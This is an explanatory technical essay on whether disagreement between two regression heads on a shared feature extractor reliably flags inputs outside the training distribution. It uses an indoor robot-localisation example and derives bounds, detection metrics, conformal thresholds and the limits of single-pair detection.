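# Disagreement between two regression heads as a detector of inputs outside the source distribution

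## The setting: labelled source data, unlabelled target data and a network with two heads

A regression model predicts a number from an input, for instance a coordinate from a set of radio readings. Engineers fit the model to labelled examples and then run it on unlabelled inputs, often without knowing whether the new inputs resemble the old ones. One check that takes little extra compute is to give a neural network two output stages, or heads. Both heads fit the labelled examples, so their predictions should be nearly equal on similar inputs. On an unfamiliar input, the examples no longer constrain the predictions to agree, so they may differ. Researchers often treat a large difference as a sign that the input lies outside the training distribution. How reliable that sign is depends on which of several meanings of "outside" they use.

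### A robot in a flat

Satellite signals reach indoor spaces poorly, so engineers locate indoor devices by local radio signals such as Wi-Fi. Walls and cabinets reflect these signals, and the mix of direct and reflected waves varies enough between spots to serve as a fingerprint. *Efficient Deep Learning Adaptation for Cross-Environment RSS-Based Indoor Localization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. In an offline phase, an operator records signals at known points and stores them with their positions. In the online phase, a program estimates a device's position by matching new readings against the stored ones. A neural network trained on the stored pairs can also compute the position directly. The fingerprints often go out of date when the surroundings change.

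Arnold and Schaich (2021), in *Indoor positioning systems*, mounted radio receivers and motion sensors on a robot vacuum cleaner and let it drive around a flat in Stuttgart, for 160 minutes in the morning and 141 minutes in the afternoon. The robot's laser scanner supplied its true position to better than a centimetre. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Bi-Regressor Network for Domain Adaptive Regression*, trained on the first run with its labels and treated the second as unlabelled. By their account someone had moved furniture in one part of the flat in between, and several new cabinets stood there. (Arnold and Schaich mention a different change, a rebuilt sensor plate on the robot. Moved furniture is easier to picture, and either change alters the readings.)

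A modest change in the surroundings can make a network much less accurate. In *FPNet*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell which of 20 spots in an office a Wi-Fi device occupied. It was right 97.52% of the time while the surroundings stayed still, but 64.59% of the time when more people were walking about and working there. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. *FedWiLoc* (2025) notes that rearranged furniture also creates new reflections. The loss of accuracy depends on the sensor, though. Arnold and Schaich found that a network using detailed Wi-Fi channel measurements lost only a little accuracy between the two runs, while one using motion and magnetic sensors lost its advantage.

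The source is the distribution behind the labelled morning data. Each source example is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of readings and y is the robot's position. The target is the distribution behind the afternoon readings, for which only x is available. Under covariate shift, the source and target have different input distributions but the same relation between input and label. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, writes this condition for image classes as a change in p(x) with p(y|x) unchanged.

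Moved furniture only partly fits that definition. Xia and colleagues point out that one location can produce quite different features before and after the change. If the new readings resemble nothing from the morning, the definition still holds, because the morning data never linked those readings to any position. But if a pattern that used to occur beside the sofa now occurs beside the door, p(y|x) has changed for that x, and a model that fits the morning data perfectly will predict the wrong position for the robot. A building also changes more than once, so *Robust Indoor Localization in Dynamic Environments* (Jiao, Wang and Han, 2025) models a series of time periods, each with its own distribution of signals. One source and one target are enough to explain the detector, though.

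### Two heads and one score

In a network with two heads, a feature extractor g turns the input x into a vector of features. Each head, h1 or h2, is a small regressor that turns this vector into a prediction. In the network of Xia and colleagues, g takes ten consecutive time steps of sensor readings and returns 512 features, and each head consists of two fully connected layers. The disagreement score is

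s(x) = |h1(g(x)) − h2(g(x))|

or the square of that difference. A position has two coordinates, so one can compute a score for each coordinate or take the distance between the two predicted points.

Suppose the two heads estimate the robot's distance from the west wall as 3.2 m and 3.3 m. The score is the difference, 0.1 m. Beside a new cabinet, they might estimate 2.1 m and 4.0 m, which raises the score to 1.9 m. The operator picks a threshold, perhaps 0.5 m, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Computing the score requires no labels, so the operator can use it on target data.

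Because both heads use the same features, the extractor runs once per input and the second head adds little computation. A deep ensemble, which consists of several separately trained networks with no shared extractor, needs several times as much. The drawback of sharing the extractor is that if g maps a strange reading and a familiar one to the same features, the two readings get the same score.

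### What "outside the source distribution" can mean

The support of a distribution is the region in which it has any probability. The density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around that point. Both concepts apply to either the raw inputs or the features, and the results may differ.

Some inputs lie outside the source support, where the source distribution has no probability. An example is a combination of reflections that the morning's furniture could not have produced at any position. Xia and colleagues call target samples far from the source distribution "source-dissimilar", and they also describe these samples as outside its support. Here, "source-dissimilar" means outside the support.

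Other inputs lie inside the support but are rare. Perhaps the robot drove behind the washing machine once in 160 minutes. A reading from there has low source density, yet it is a genuine draw from the source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that such outliers need not mean that any shift has taken place. In practice it is hard to tell a rare input from one outside the support, since a finite sample does not show where the support ends. (A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so strictly speaking nothing ever lies outside it.)

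Low density and distance from the data are also different properties. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) illustrates this with a Gaussian in many dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell around it. With 512 independent standard normal features, the shell has a radius of about √512, or 22.6, so a point at the centre very likely has no training example near it.

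Finally, the target may be a different mixture of familiar inputs. Suppose the robot spent a fifth of the morning in the kitchen and four fifths of the afternoon there, with all the furniture in place. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, because p(x) has changed. But each afternoon reading could easily have occurred in the morning, and the heads are as accurate on it as they were before. Disagreement on single inputs therefore can't reveal the change, and detecting it would require comparing whole batches of readings.

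Writers on the subject do not distinguish these meanings. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that the ambiguity lets people mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detection concerns inputs from new classes, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Regression has no classes, so that meaning does not apply here.

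### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong predictions and noisy labels

An input can be outside the source distribution in any of these senses and still get a correct prediction. In the office experiment of Tao and colleagues, every test input from the busy office came from changed surroundings, and the network still placed 64.59% of them correctly. A perfect detector of the change would have flagged them all, with nearly two alarms over correct predictions for every alarm over a wrong one. In the still office, where nothing had changed, the network got 2.48% of the positions wrong, and the same detector would have missed all of those errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats error detection as a separate task, and its experiments show that very good results at detecting outside inputs can give a false impression of safety.

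Predictions can be wrong because of noise in the labels or uncertainty about the function from x to y. Label noise, called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in y that remains when x is fixed. Uncertainty about the function, called epistemic uncertainty, arises where the training data are too sparse to determine the function. Collecting more data of the same kind in the same regions of x reduces epistemic uncertainty but not label noise.

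Suppose two spots, 1 m and 5 m from the west wall, produce identical readings, and the robot visits them equally often. Two heads that minimize squared error will both predict the average, 3 m, so they agree exactly even though each is 2 m off every time. With these sensors the error is pure noise, and disagreement does not detect it. In a corner without training data, no label directly constrains either head, so any gap between their predictions reflects ignorance. Disagreement is therefore a sensible signal only for ignorance. Li and colleagues describe a related confusion in detectors built on classifiers, which flag an input as foreign when the right class is uncertain.

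### Grading a detector

To grade a detector one needs test inputs whose origin is known. Take ten invented readings, five from the source and five from outside its support, with these disagreement scores:

| Origin | Scores in metres |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 |
| Outside | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 1.20, 2.00 |

A threshold of 0.5 m flags four of the five outside readings and one of the five source readings, so the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20%. These rates vary with the threshold, so comparing detectors requires a summary that does not depend on one arbitrary threshold.

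AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outside input scores higher than a randomly chosen source input, with ties counting half. The table gives 25 pairs of one outside input and one source input. The outside reading at 0.35 is higher than three source readings, those at 0.60 and 0.80 are each higher than four, and the other two are higher than all five. The outside input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. An uninformative score would give 0.5.

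FPR95 is the percentage of outside inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the source inputs. Lower is better. With only five source readings, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it rises to 0.90. Three of the five outside readings then pass as well, which gives an FPR95 of 60%. Some researchers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the outside inputs and report the percentage of source inputs that the detector wrongly flags. That version gives 40% on the same ten readings, so an FPR95 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

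FPR95 is also sensitive to a few odd source inputs. Changing the source score of 0.90 to 0.50 lowers FPR95, in the original sense, from 60% to 20%, but raises AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.92. Neither measure depends on how common outside inputs are, but the share of alarms that are genuine does. If 10 of 1,000 target readings lie outside the support and the rates in the table still hold, the 0.5 m threshold flags 8 of those 10 and 198 of the other 990, so about one alarm in 26 is genuine.

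### From query by committee to two heads

The use of disagreement is older than the two-headed network, and it began as a way to save on labelling. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, trained a committee of models on the same examples and then asked for the label of an input that half the committee classified as positive and half as negative. Their simplest case is a guessing game. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each answer tells the player whether a guess was too high or too low. Suppose the answers so far put the number between 0.3 and 0.5. Each committee member is a random draw from that interval, say 0.34 and 0.45. The two members disagree only about guesses between 0.34 and 0.45, all of which lie in the region that the answers have left open. (They agree about 0.32, which is open too.)

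A query that splits the remaining possibilities evenly yields one bit of information. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) analysed the committee of two and showed that if the information gained per query stays above some positive bound, the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of queries. The original analysis by Seung and colleagues concerned noiseless yes-or-no answers and a rule that the models could represent perfectly, and did not address a change of distribution.

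Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, extended the idea to regression. They measured how far the predictions of several networks, which shared no extractor, spread on unlabelled inputs, and derived an identity that links this spread to the error. In one test, five networks learned a square wave, and each new example was the input with the largest disagreement out of 800 random inputs. The networks generalized significantly better than with randomly chosen examples. Krogh and Vedelsby also argued that if all the networks fit the same examples closely, an input with large disagreement cannot lie close to any of those examples. Later detectors rely on this inference. Small disagreement, they added, does not guarantee a small error.

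Saito, Watanabe and colleagues introduced the second distribution in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). Their method places two classifiers on one extractor and trains them to disagree on target images. Their "key intuition" was that the two classifiers are likely to assign different classes to target samples outside the source support. Xia and colleagues adapted the design to regression in 2022 and made a stronger claim. They count a target sample as source-dissimilar "with high confidence" if the two regressors differ on it. Their experiments measure how much adaptation reduces prediction errors, but they report no AUROC, FPR95 or other detection score, so only their argument supports the claim of high confidence.

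## What large disagreement shows and what small disagreement does not

The argument for using disagreement as a detector has four steps:

1. Both heads are accurate on source inputs.
2. They therefore agree on source inputs.
3. They differ on source-dissimilar inputs, meaning here inputs outside the source support.
4. Disagreement therefore marks source-dissimilar inputs.

Xia and colleagues write that "two regressors easily produce inconsistent prediction on source-dissimilar target instances". They credit this to "the voting strategy" and give no further argument for it. But their claim to recognise source-dissimilar samples "with high confidence" requires the converse, that inputs on which the regressors disagree are dissimilar to the source. This does not follow, because the regressors may also disagree on inputs that resemble the source.

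If the heads are accurate enough on source data that they almost never disagree strongly there, a large disagreement is some evidence that an input lies outside the source distribution. How many outside inputs the detector catches depends on whether the heads disagree outside the source support, which their source accuracy does not establish. In their version for classifiers, Saito and colleagues assumed source accuracy, calling the assumption realistic because source labels are available, and offered disagreement outside the support as an intuition.

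### Accurate heads rarely disagree on source inputs

Let f(x) be the true regression function, which is the average label of source examples with input x. Let e1 and e2 be the two heads' mean squared distances from f over the source distribution. At a single input, write a and b for the heads' errors, h1(g(x)) − f(x) and h2(g(x)) − f(x). The disagreement is |a − b|, and

(a − b)² = 2a² + 2b² − (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b².

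Averaging both sides over the source shows that the mean squared disagreement is at most 2(e1 + e2).

Markov's inequality turns this average into a statement about individual inputs. If a share q of the inputs have a squared disagreement of at least t², those inputs alone contribute at least q·t² to the mean, so q cannot exceed the mean divided by t². Hence

share of source inputs with s(x) ≥ t ≤ 2(e1 + e2)/t².

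Suppose each head estimates the robot's distance from the west wall with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 m, so that e1 = e2 = 0.01 m². Then the heads can disagree by 1 m or more on at most 4% of source readings. At a threshold of 0.5 m the limit is 16%, and at 0.2 m or below it is uninformative because it is 100% or more.

This worst case occurs only if the heads err by equal amounts in opposite directions and disagree by exactly 1 m on 4% of the readings and by zero on the rest. If the disagreement were normally distributed around zero with the same mean square, it would reach 1 m on fewer than one source reading in a million.

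However, a low average error still allows large errors in a small region. Suppose 1% of source readings come from behind the washing machine and both heads are perfect everywhere else. With the same e1 and e2, each head can then be 1 m off behind the washing machine, in opposite directions, so the heads disagree by 2 m on every reading from there, even though these readings lie inside the support. A large disagreement may therefore mean that the input is outside the support, or only that it comes from a region that the heads fit badly, perhaps because the source density is low there.

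An engineer cannot compute e1 and e2 directly because f is unobserved. The bound still holds if the mean squared error on held-out labels replaces them, but this error is larger because it includes the variance of the label noise, so the bound can be too loose to be useful. With label noise of 0.5 m, for example, each measured error is 0.26 m², and the limit at 1 m becomes 104%. Measuring the disagreement itself on held-out source inputs is better and requires no labels.

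### Setting the threshold on held-out source data

The engineer can set aside n source inputs before training, score them afterwards, and pick a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a precise form of this procedure, which works with any score. For a score that is high on suspicious inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

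p(x) = (1 + number of held-out source inputs that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

If x also comes from the source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, leaving ties aside. With 99 held-out readings, a new source reading has a 5% chance of being among the five highest of the 100, which is exactly when p(x) ≤ 0.05. Flagging every input with p(x) ≤ 0.05 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, even if the heads are inaccurate.

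It does require two other conditions, which *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, also lists. The score must be trained independently of the held-out data, and the held-out and new inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Sensor data from a single drive easily violate both conditions. Neighbouring readings are almost identical, so a randomly chosen held-out reading closely matches some in the training set. The heads will tend to disagree too little on it, which makes the threshold too low. Holding out a whole stretch of the drive reduces the problem.

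The 5% is also an average over possible held-out sets. As Bates and colleagues explain, the actual rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 held-out readings, the rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be unusual. With 999 readings, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

A different mixture of familiar inputs can raise the rate much further. If the robot's share of time in the kitchen again rises from a fifth to four fifths, and all the false alarms come from kitchen readings, a threshold that flags 5% of the morning's readings will flag 20% of the afternoon's, even though every reading lies inside the source support.

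The guarantee applies only to false alarms. If an engineer replaced the disagreement score with a new random number for each input, the procedure would still flag 5% of source inputs, but it would also flag just 5% of outside inputs, which is no better than chance.

### Nothing in the source data makes the heads differ elsewhere

A better detection rate depends on the claim that the heads differ outside the support, and a single input variable is enough to show that this is an assumption. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor and receives one signal, x. Source readings fill the interval from 0 to 1, and there the true position is y = x. For readings above 1, which lie outside the support, the position stays at 1 because the corridor ends. The relation between x and y is the same in source and target, so this is covariate shift. Now take the heads

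h1(x) = x and h2(x) = x + c·max(0, x − 1).

For every value of c, both heads are perfect on the source. At x = 3 their disagreement is 2|c|. With c = 1 it is 2, and the detector works. With c = 0 the heads agree, but both predict 3 where the truth is 1. Since c has no effect on any source prediction, the labelled data provide no basis for choosing one value over another. The value of c depends on how the engineer initialises and trains the heads.

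In practice, ordinary training may well produce a c close to 0. Xia and colleagues write that fitting both regressors to the source "likely yields two identical regressors", and Saito and colleagues raise the same concern about their classifiers. Both groups therefore add a training step that pushes the heads apart on target inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby described the underlying problem in 1994, noting that ensemble members with a strong shared bias implement very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set.

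More source data can make detection worse. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited source data, uncertainty about a model's parameters vanishes, but inputs from other distributions still exist. They trained a linear layer on fixed image features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, uncertainty about the layer's weights shrank and detection became worse. Their model was a classifier, but a linear layer on fixed features is very close to a head on a shared extractor. More data improve the bound on source disagreement, but may also remove the differences between heads that detection depends on.

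Replacing disagreement with another score would not avoid the problem altogether. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no score can detect every shift. The proof requires only that the score give some different inputs the same value. For example, suppose the source readings with a disagreement of 0.1 m come from both the kitchen and the hall. A target distribution could give all their probability to the kitchen readings, and shift probability in the same way among the readings at every other score. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so any threshold flags source and target inputs equally often.

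That construction keeps the target inside the source support. If the supports do not overlap, the true source density would separate the two perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues also note, but an engineer has only a finite sample. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that disjoint supports do not make detection learnable from such a sample. Too many source distributions fit it, and a point between the examples could belong to the source or not. Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width separates the supports. Their procedure then amounts to accepting an input that lies within that width of some source example and flagging all others. In the corridor it would flag x = 3 whatever the value of c, if the gap is narrower than 2.

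### How many flags are correct

When outside inputs are rare, even a detector that works can leave most of its flags wrong, as in the ten-reading example, where only one alarm in 26 was genuine. Let π be the share of target inputs outside the source support, d the share of these that the detector flags, and r its false-alarm rate on the other inputs. By Bayes' theorem,

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)r).

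Suppose 1% of the target inputs are outside the source distribution, and the detector catches 50% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are outside, and the detector flags 50 of these. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. So 50 of the 545 flags are correct, or about 9%.

Whether disagreement indicates dissimilarity "with high confidence" therefore depends on the fraction of target inputs that are outside the source distribution, which the heads' outputs do not provide. If half the target inputs were outside, 91% of the inputs flagged by the same detector would be outside. A low score is also weak evidence when outside inputs are rare. In the example, 50 of the 9,455 unflagged inputs are outside, or 0.5%, compared with 1% of all inputs.

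Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If the detector caught all 100 outside inputs, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, with detection still at 50%, would raise that to 50%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. In his example, 20 of a million daily log records belong to an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be genuine.

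Conformal p-values make it possible to control the share of wrong flags without knowing π. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m target inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, on average over held-out sets, the expected share of wrong flags is then at most α. The procedure needs a large held-out set, however, and may flag nothing. To flag 10 of 1,000 readings with α = 10%, it needs ten p-values of 0.001 or less. With n held-out readings, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 999. If n is exactly 999, each of the ten flagged readings must have a higher disagreement than every held-out reading.

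### Large disagreement proves an error

One conclusion about a single input needs no assumption about distributions. Whatever the true label y is, the triangle inequality gives

|h1 − h2| ≤ |h1 − y| + |h2 − y|,

where h1 and h2 now stand for the two predictions. The two errors add up to at least the disagreement, so at least one head is wrong by at least half of it. If the heads place the robot 2.1 m and 4.0 m from the wall, one of them is off by 0.95 m or more, wherever the robot is and whether or not anyone has moved the furniture.

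The disagreement does not identify the worse head, and the average of the two predictions may still be right. The ambiguity decomposition of Krogh and Vedelsby makes this exact. Write h̄ for the average prediction. The heads then lie at h̄ + (h1 − h2)/2 and h̄ − (h1 − h2)/2. Squaring their distances from y and averaging cancels the cross terms, which leaves

(h̄ − y)² = ½[(h1 − y)² + (h2 − y)²] − ¼(h1 − h2)².

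The left side is the squared error of the average prediction. On the right, the first term is the average squared error of the two heads, and the second is the ambiguity, a quarter of the squared disagreement. As *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes, the ambiguity does not depend on y, so computing it requires no label. The identity holds only for squared error and, according to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), only when the combined prediction is a plain average.

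In the example the heads disagree by 1.9 m, so the ambiguity is 1.9²/4, or about 0.90 m², whatever the robot's true distance from the wall. If the robot is 3.05 m from the wall, each head is off by 0.95 m and their average is exactly right. If it is 5 m away, the heads are off by 2.9 m and 1.0 m, and their average is off by 1.95 m.

Since the left side cannot be negative, the heads' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. The ambiguity sets no upper limit on that error, so a small disagreement does not establish that either head is right, and both can be far off even when the ambiguity is zero. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid bad predictions therefore has good reason to distrust at least one head when the disagreement is large, even if the input comes from the source distribution.

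### A change that the inputs do not reveal

Both heads take only x as input, so the score cannot respond to a change in the relation between input and label. Suppose the afternoon's readings have the same distribution as the morning's, but each pattern now corresponds to a different position. The disagreement scores then have the same distribution in both periods, and the AUROC is 0.5. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the general rule for data streams that without labels, one can detect only changes that affect the inputs.

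*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same, no combination of scores from a fixed model can detect a change better than chance, even when the scores are pooled over many inputs. In an accompanying test, scores pooled over 10,000 images detected image corruption with an AUROC of 0.955, but the AUROC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed.

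Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, found the same limitation in data on 1.37 million loans. When only the relation between a loan's features and its outcome changed, none of the four label-free monitors changed at all, and none could have, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Solozobov also lists disagreement between models as a way to detect such changes, unless all the models degrade identically, but did not test it. With fixed models, this method can work only if the inputs change too.

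The assumption of covariate shift excludes this case, because it says that the relation between x and y stays the same. The bound on source disagreement and the false-alarm rate do not depend on this assumption, because they concern only the source. The proof that one head is wrong does not depend on it either, because it holds for any label. But an engineer who treats a familiar-looking input as safe is relying on the assumption. If it holds, a prediction for a familiar reading is as good in the afternoon as it was in the morning. If it fails, both heads may place the robot beside the sofa, with predictions 0.1 m apart, when it is at the door. To notice the error, the engineer would need the robot's true position for at least a few afternoon readings.

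## How much one pair of linear heads can detect

In the corridor example, the detector worked only if training happened to give the two heads different slopes beyond the source data. For linear heads on a fixed extractor, one can calculate how much the two will differ by chance alone. A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Linear heads are a simplification, since the heads of Xia and colleagues have two layers. Each head is fitted to its own sample of source data, because two least-squares heads fitted to the same sample would normally be identical.

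### Average disagreement is a distance

Let z = g(x) be the vector of N features, centred so that each has mean zero over the source, and let w1 and w2 be the weights of the two heads. Their disagreement is

|w1·z − w2·z| = |v·z|, where v = w1 − w2.

Suppose that the true relation is linear in the features, so that y = β·z + ε, and that the noise ε has the same variance σ² everywhere. The first head sees n examples, whose features form the rows of a matrix Z1. If n is larger than N, least squares gives

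w1 = (Z1ᵀZ1)⁻¹Z1ᵀy1 = β + (Z1ᵀZ1)⁻¹Z1ᵀε1,

and the same holds for w2. Subtracting one from the other removes β, so only the noise makes the heads differ. The noise in the two samples is independent, so the variances add:

E[(v·z)²] = σ²·zᵀ(Z1ᵀZ1)⁻¹z + σ²·zᵀ(Z2ᵀZ2)⁻¹z.

Statisticians call zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z the leverage of z. It is large when z points in a direction along which the training examples vary little. In a large sample ZᵀZ is close to nΣ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the source features, so

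E[(v·z)²] ≈ (2σ²/n)·zᵀΣ⁻¹z.

The last factor is the squared Mahalanobis distance of z from the source mean. This distance measures each direction in units of the source's standard deviation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a step of 1 from the mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first feature and 100 along the second.

With 512 features, the squared distance of a source input averages 512. If each head learns from 10,000 examples with label noise of 0.5 m, the root-mean-square disagreement is about 0.16 m at a typical source input and about 0.48 m at an input three times as far away.

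Averaged over many pairs, then, disagreement ranks inputs by their distance from the source features. But computing that distance requires only the features, not labels or heads. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents feature distance as a replacement for the variance among many trained models. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) treats the Mahalanobis distance and the disagreement of linear heads as two scores of the same feature geometry.

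Gillis and Spadon's results on image classifiers suggest that the two scores can disagree in practice. They compared the disagreement of 32 linear heads with a label-free score related to the Mahalanobis distance, which is the size of 32 linear outputs trained to be near zero on source features. The source was half the classes of a set of small photographs, and the outside inputs were pictures of house numbers. On a small network, the label-free score had an AUROC of 0.223, meaning that it was usually lower, indicating a more typical input, for the house numbers than for the photographs. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.697. On a stronger network, the AUROC was 0.792 for the label-free score and 0.845 for disagreement. The heads were classifiers trained on one shared sample, so the leverage formula does not describe them exactly.

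The two heads agree perfectly at the centre of a Gaussian source in 512 dimensions, where leverage is zero, even though there are almost no training examples there.

### The slab that one pair misses

Training fixes a single v for a pair of heads, so their disagreement measures distance along only one direction. Suppose there are two features, rescaled so that the source is a standard Gaussian, and v = (0.3, −0.4). The points (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2.4, 1.8) are equally far from the centre, but the disagreements there are 0.9, 1.2 and 0. The heads also agree exactly at (240, 180), which is a hundred times as far from the centre as (2.4, 1.8).

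For a threshold t, the pair misses every input with |v·z| < t. These inputs fill a slab between two parallel planes, 2t/‖v‖ thick and unbounded in all other directions. In the example, with a threshold of 0.98, the pair flags 5% of source inputs and only (0, 3) of the four points.

How much this weakens detection depends on where the target inputs lie. The following calculation assumes Gaussian features in many dimensions, transformed to be uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so "source-dissimilar" here means far from the source mean, where density is very low. For source inputs, v·z is then normal with standard deviation ‖v‖, and a threshold of 1.96‖v‖ flags 5% of them.

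If the target inputs lie three times as far out as typical source inputs, in random directions, their values of v·z are very nearly normal with standard deviation 3‖v‖. The pair flags a target input when |v·z| exceeds 1.96‖v‖, which is 1.96/3, or 0.653, of that standard deviation. This happens 51% of the time. The AUROC is (2/π)·arctan 3, or about 0.80.

The distance itself would separate these inputs almost perfectly. With 512 features, source inputs lie at a distance of about 22.6 ± 0.7, and the target inputs lie at 67.9. One pair of heads discards nearly all of that information and detects only 51% of the target inputs, with a 5% false alarm rate. These rates are close to those in the earlier base-rate example, where only about 9% of flags were correct when 1% of inputs were outside the source distribution.

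Greater distance helps slowly. The pair catches 84% of targets ten times as far out as source inputs, and the targets would have to be about 31 times as far out before it caught 95%. More source data do not help at all. They shrink ‖v‖, but the threshold shrinks with it, so both σ and n drop out of the detection rate. (Li and colleagues saw detection get worse with more data. This model does not reproduce that loss, provided the engineer resets the threshold.)

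### More heads measure more directions

With K heads, a natural score is the variance of their predictions. If each head learns from its own sample, the weight differences span K − 1 directions. When N is much larger than K, the score of a source input is then proportional to a sum of K − 1 squared independent standard normal variables, which follows a chi-squared distribution. For a target input three times as far out, the sum is nine times as large on average. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the source scores, the calculation gives:

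| Heads | Directions measured | Source inputs flagged | Target inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | 5% | 72% |
| 5 | 4 | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 99% |

The detection rate climbs quickly because an input is now missed only if its projection is small in every measured direction. Even so, ten heads on 512 features leave 503 directions unmeasured, and a target that shifts only within those directions gets the same score however far it shifts. A random shift would almost never lie entirely within them, but a systematic one could.

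The extra heads need data as well. Splitting 10,000 examples among ten heads leaves each with 1,000, about twice the number of features. For Gaussian features, the noise variance of a head's predictions is proportional to 1/(n − N − 1), so each head has almost 20 times the noise variance of one head trained on all 10,000 examples. Averaging the ten heads' predictions reduces this to about twice.

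### When every target input moves the same way

Assuming random directions is optimistic for the robot's flat, because a new cabinet may push many readings in the same direction in feature space. In the extreme case, all target inputs cluster around one point, three times as far out as the source. A single pair then gives them all nearly the same score, so it detects either all of them or none. About 51% of pairs would detect them.

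A less extreme version shifts the whole source distribution, without changing its shape, until the root-mean-square distance of its points from the original centre triples. Each pair's scores now vary somewhat across the target inputs, so a pair no longer catches either all of them or none. But a quarter of all pairs would still catch fewer than 15% of the target inputs, and another quarter would catch more than 90%. The average over pairs is again 51%.

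An engineer with only one pair of heads cannot tell from its scores whether it can detect a given shift. Low disagreement on every afternoon reading could mean that nothing has changed, or that the change runs parallel to the slab. In a published test with one shift and one pair of heads, a good or bad AUROC may also be mostly luck, so such a test needs many independently trained pairs. Training the heads to disagree on the target inputs would turn v towards the shift.

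### Random features and three kinds of disagreement

So far the extractor has been fixed and arbitrary. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) derives the average squared disagreement when the extractor is random. In its model, source inputs are Gaussian vectors of dimension d, and labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. The extractor multiplies the input by a matrix W of random numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of the N results. Only the linear head is trained, by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

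Target inputs are also Gaussian but have a different covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues do not consider changes in the mean. Since disagreement does not involve the target labels, their formulas hold under covariate shift and would also hold if the relation between x and y changed.

They distinguish three kinds of disagreement by what the two models have in common:

| Kind | Random extractor | Training sample |
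|---|---|---|
| Independent | separate | separate |
| Shared-sample | separate | shared |
| Shared-weight | shared | separate |

In the shared-weight case, two heads share one extractor, and each is trained on its own sample. Independent disagreement compares two complete networks trained on different data. Shared-sample disagreement corresponds to a small deep ensemble in which every network is trained on the same examples.

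For each kind, Lee and colleagues derive the limit of the average squared disagreement, on source and on target, as n, d and N grow in fixed proportion. All the formulas depend on a single unknown number, found by solving one equation. In simulations with d = 512 and n = 1,024, averaged over 300 trials, the measured disagreement closely matched the formulas.

The shared-weight formula contains the leverage result. With no ridge penalty and fewer features than examples, some algebra reduces it on the source to

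2(σ² + b)·N/(n − N),

where b is the variance of the part of the true function that no linear head on these features can represent. This is twice the effective noise variance times the average leverage of a source input. On the target, the formula multiplies this by the ratio of average target leverage to average source leverage. So if the new covariance puts more variance where the source features had little, average disagreement rises.

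The disagreement can also fall as inputs move away from the source data. Suppose the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Halving an input then halves every feature and every prediction, which cuts the squared disagreement to a quarter. In many dimensions, such half-length inputs are far from all source examples, but an engineer who flags high disagreement would mistake them for unusually familiar inputs.

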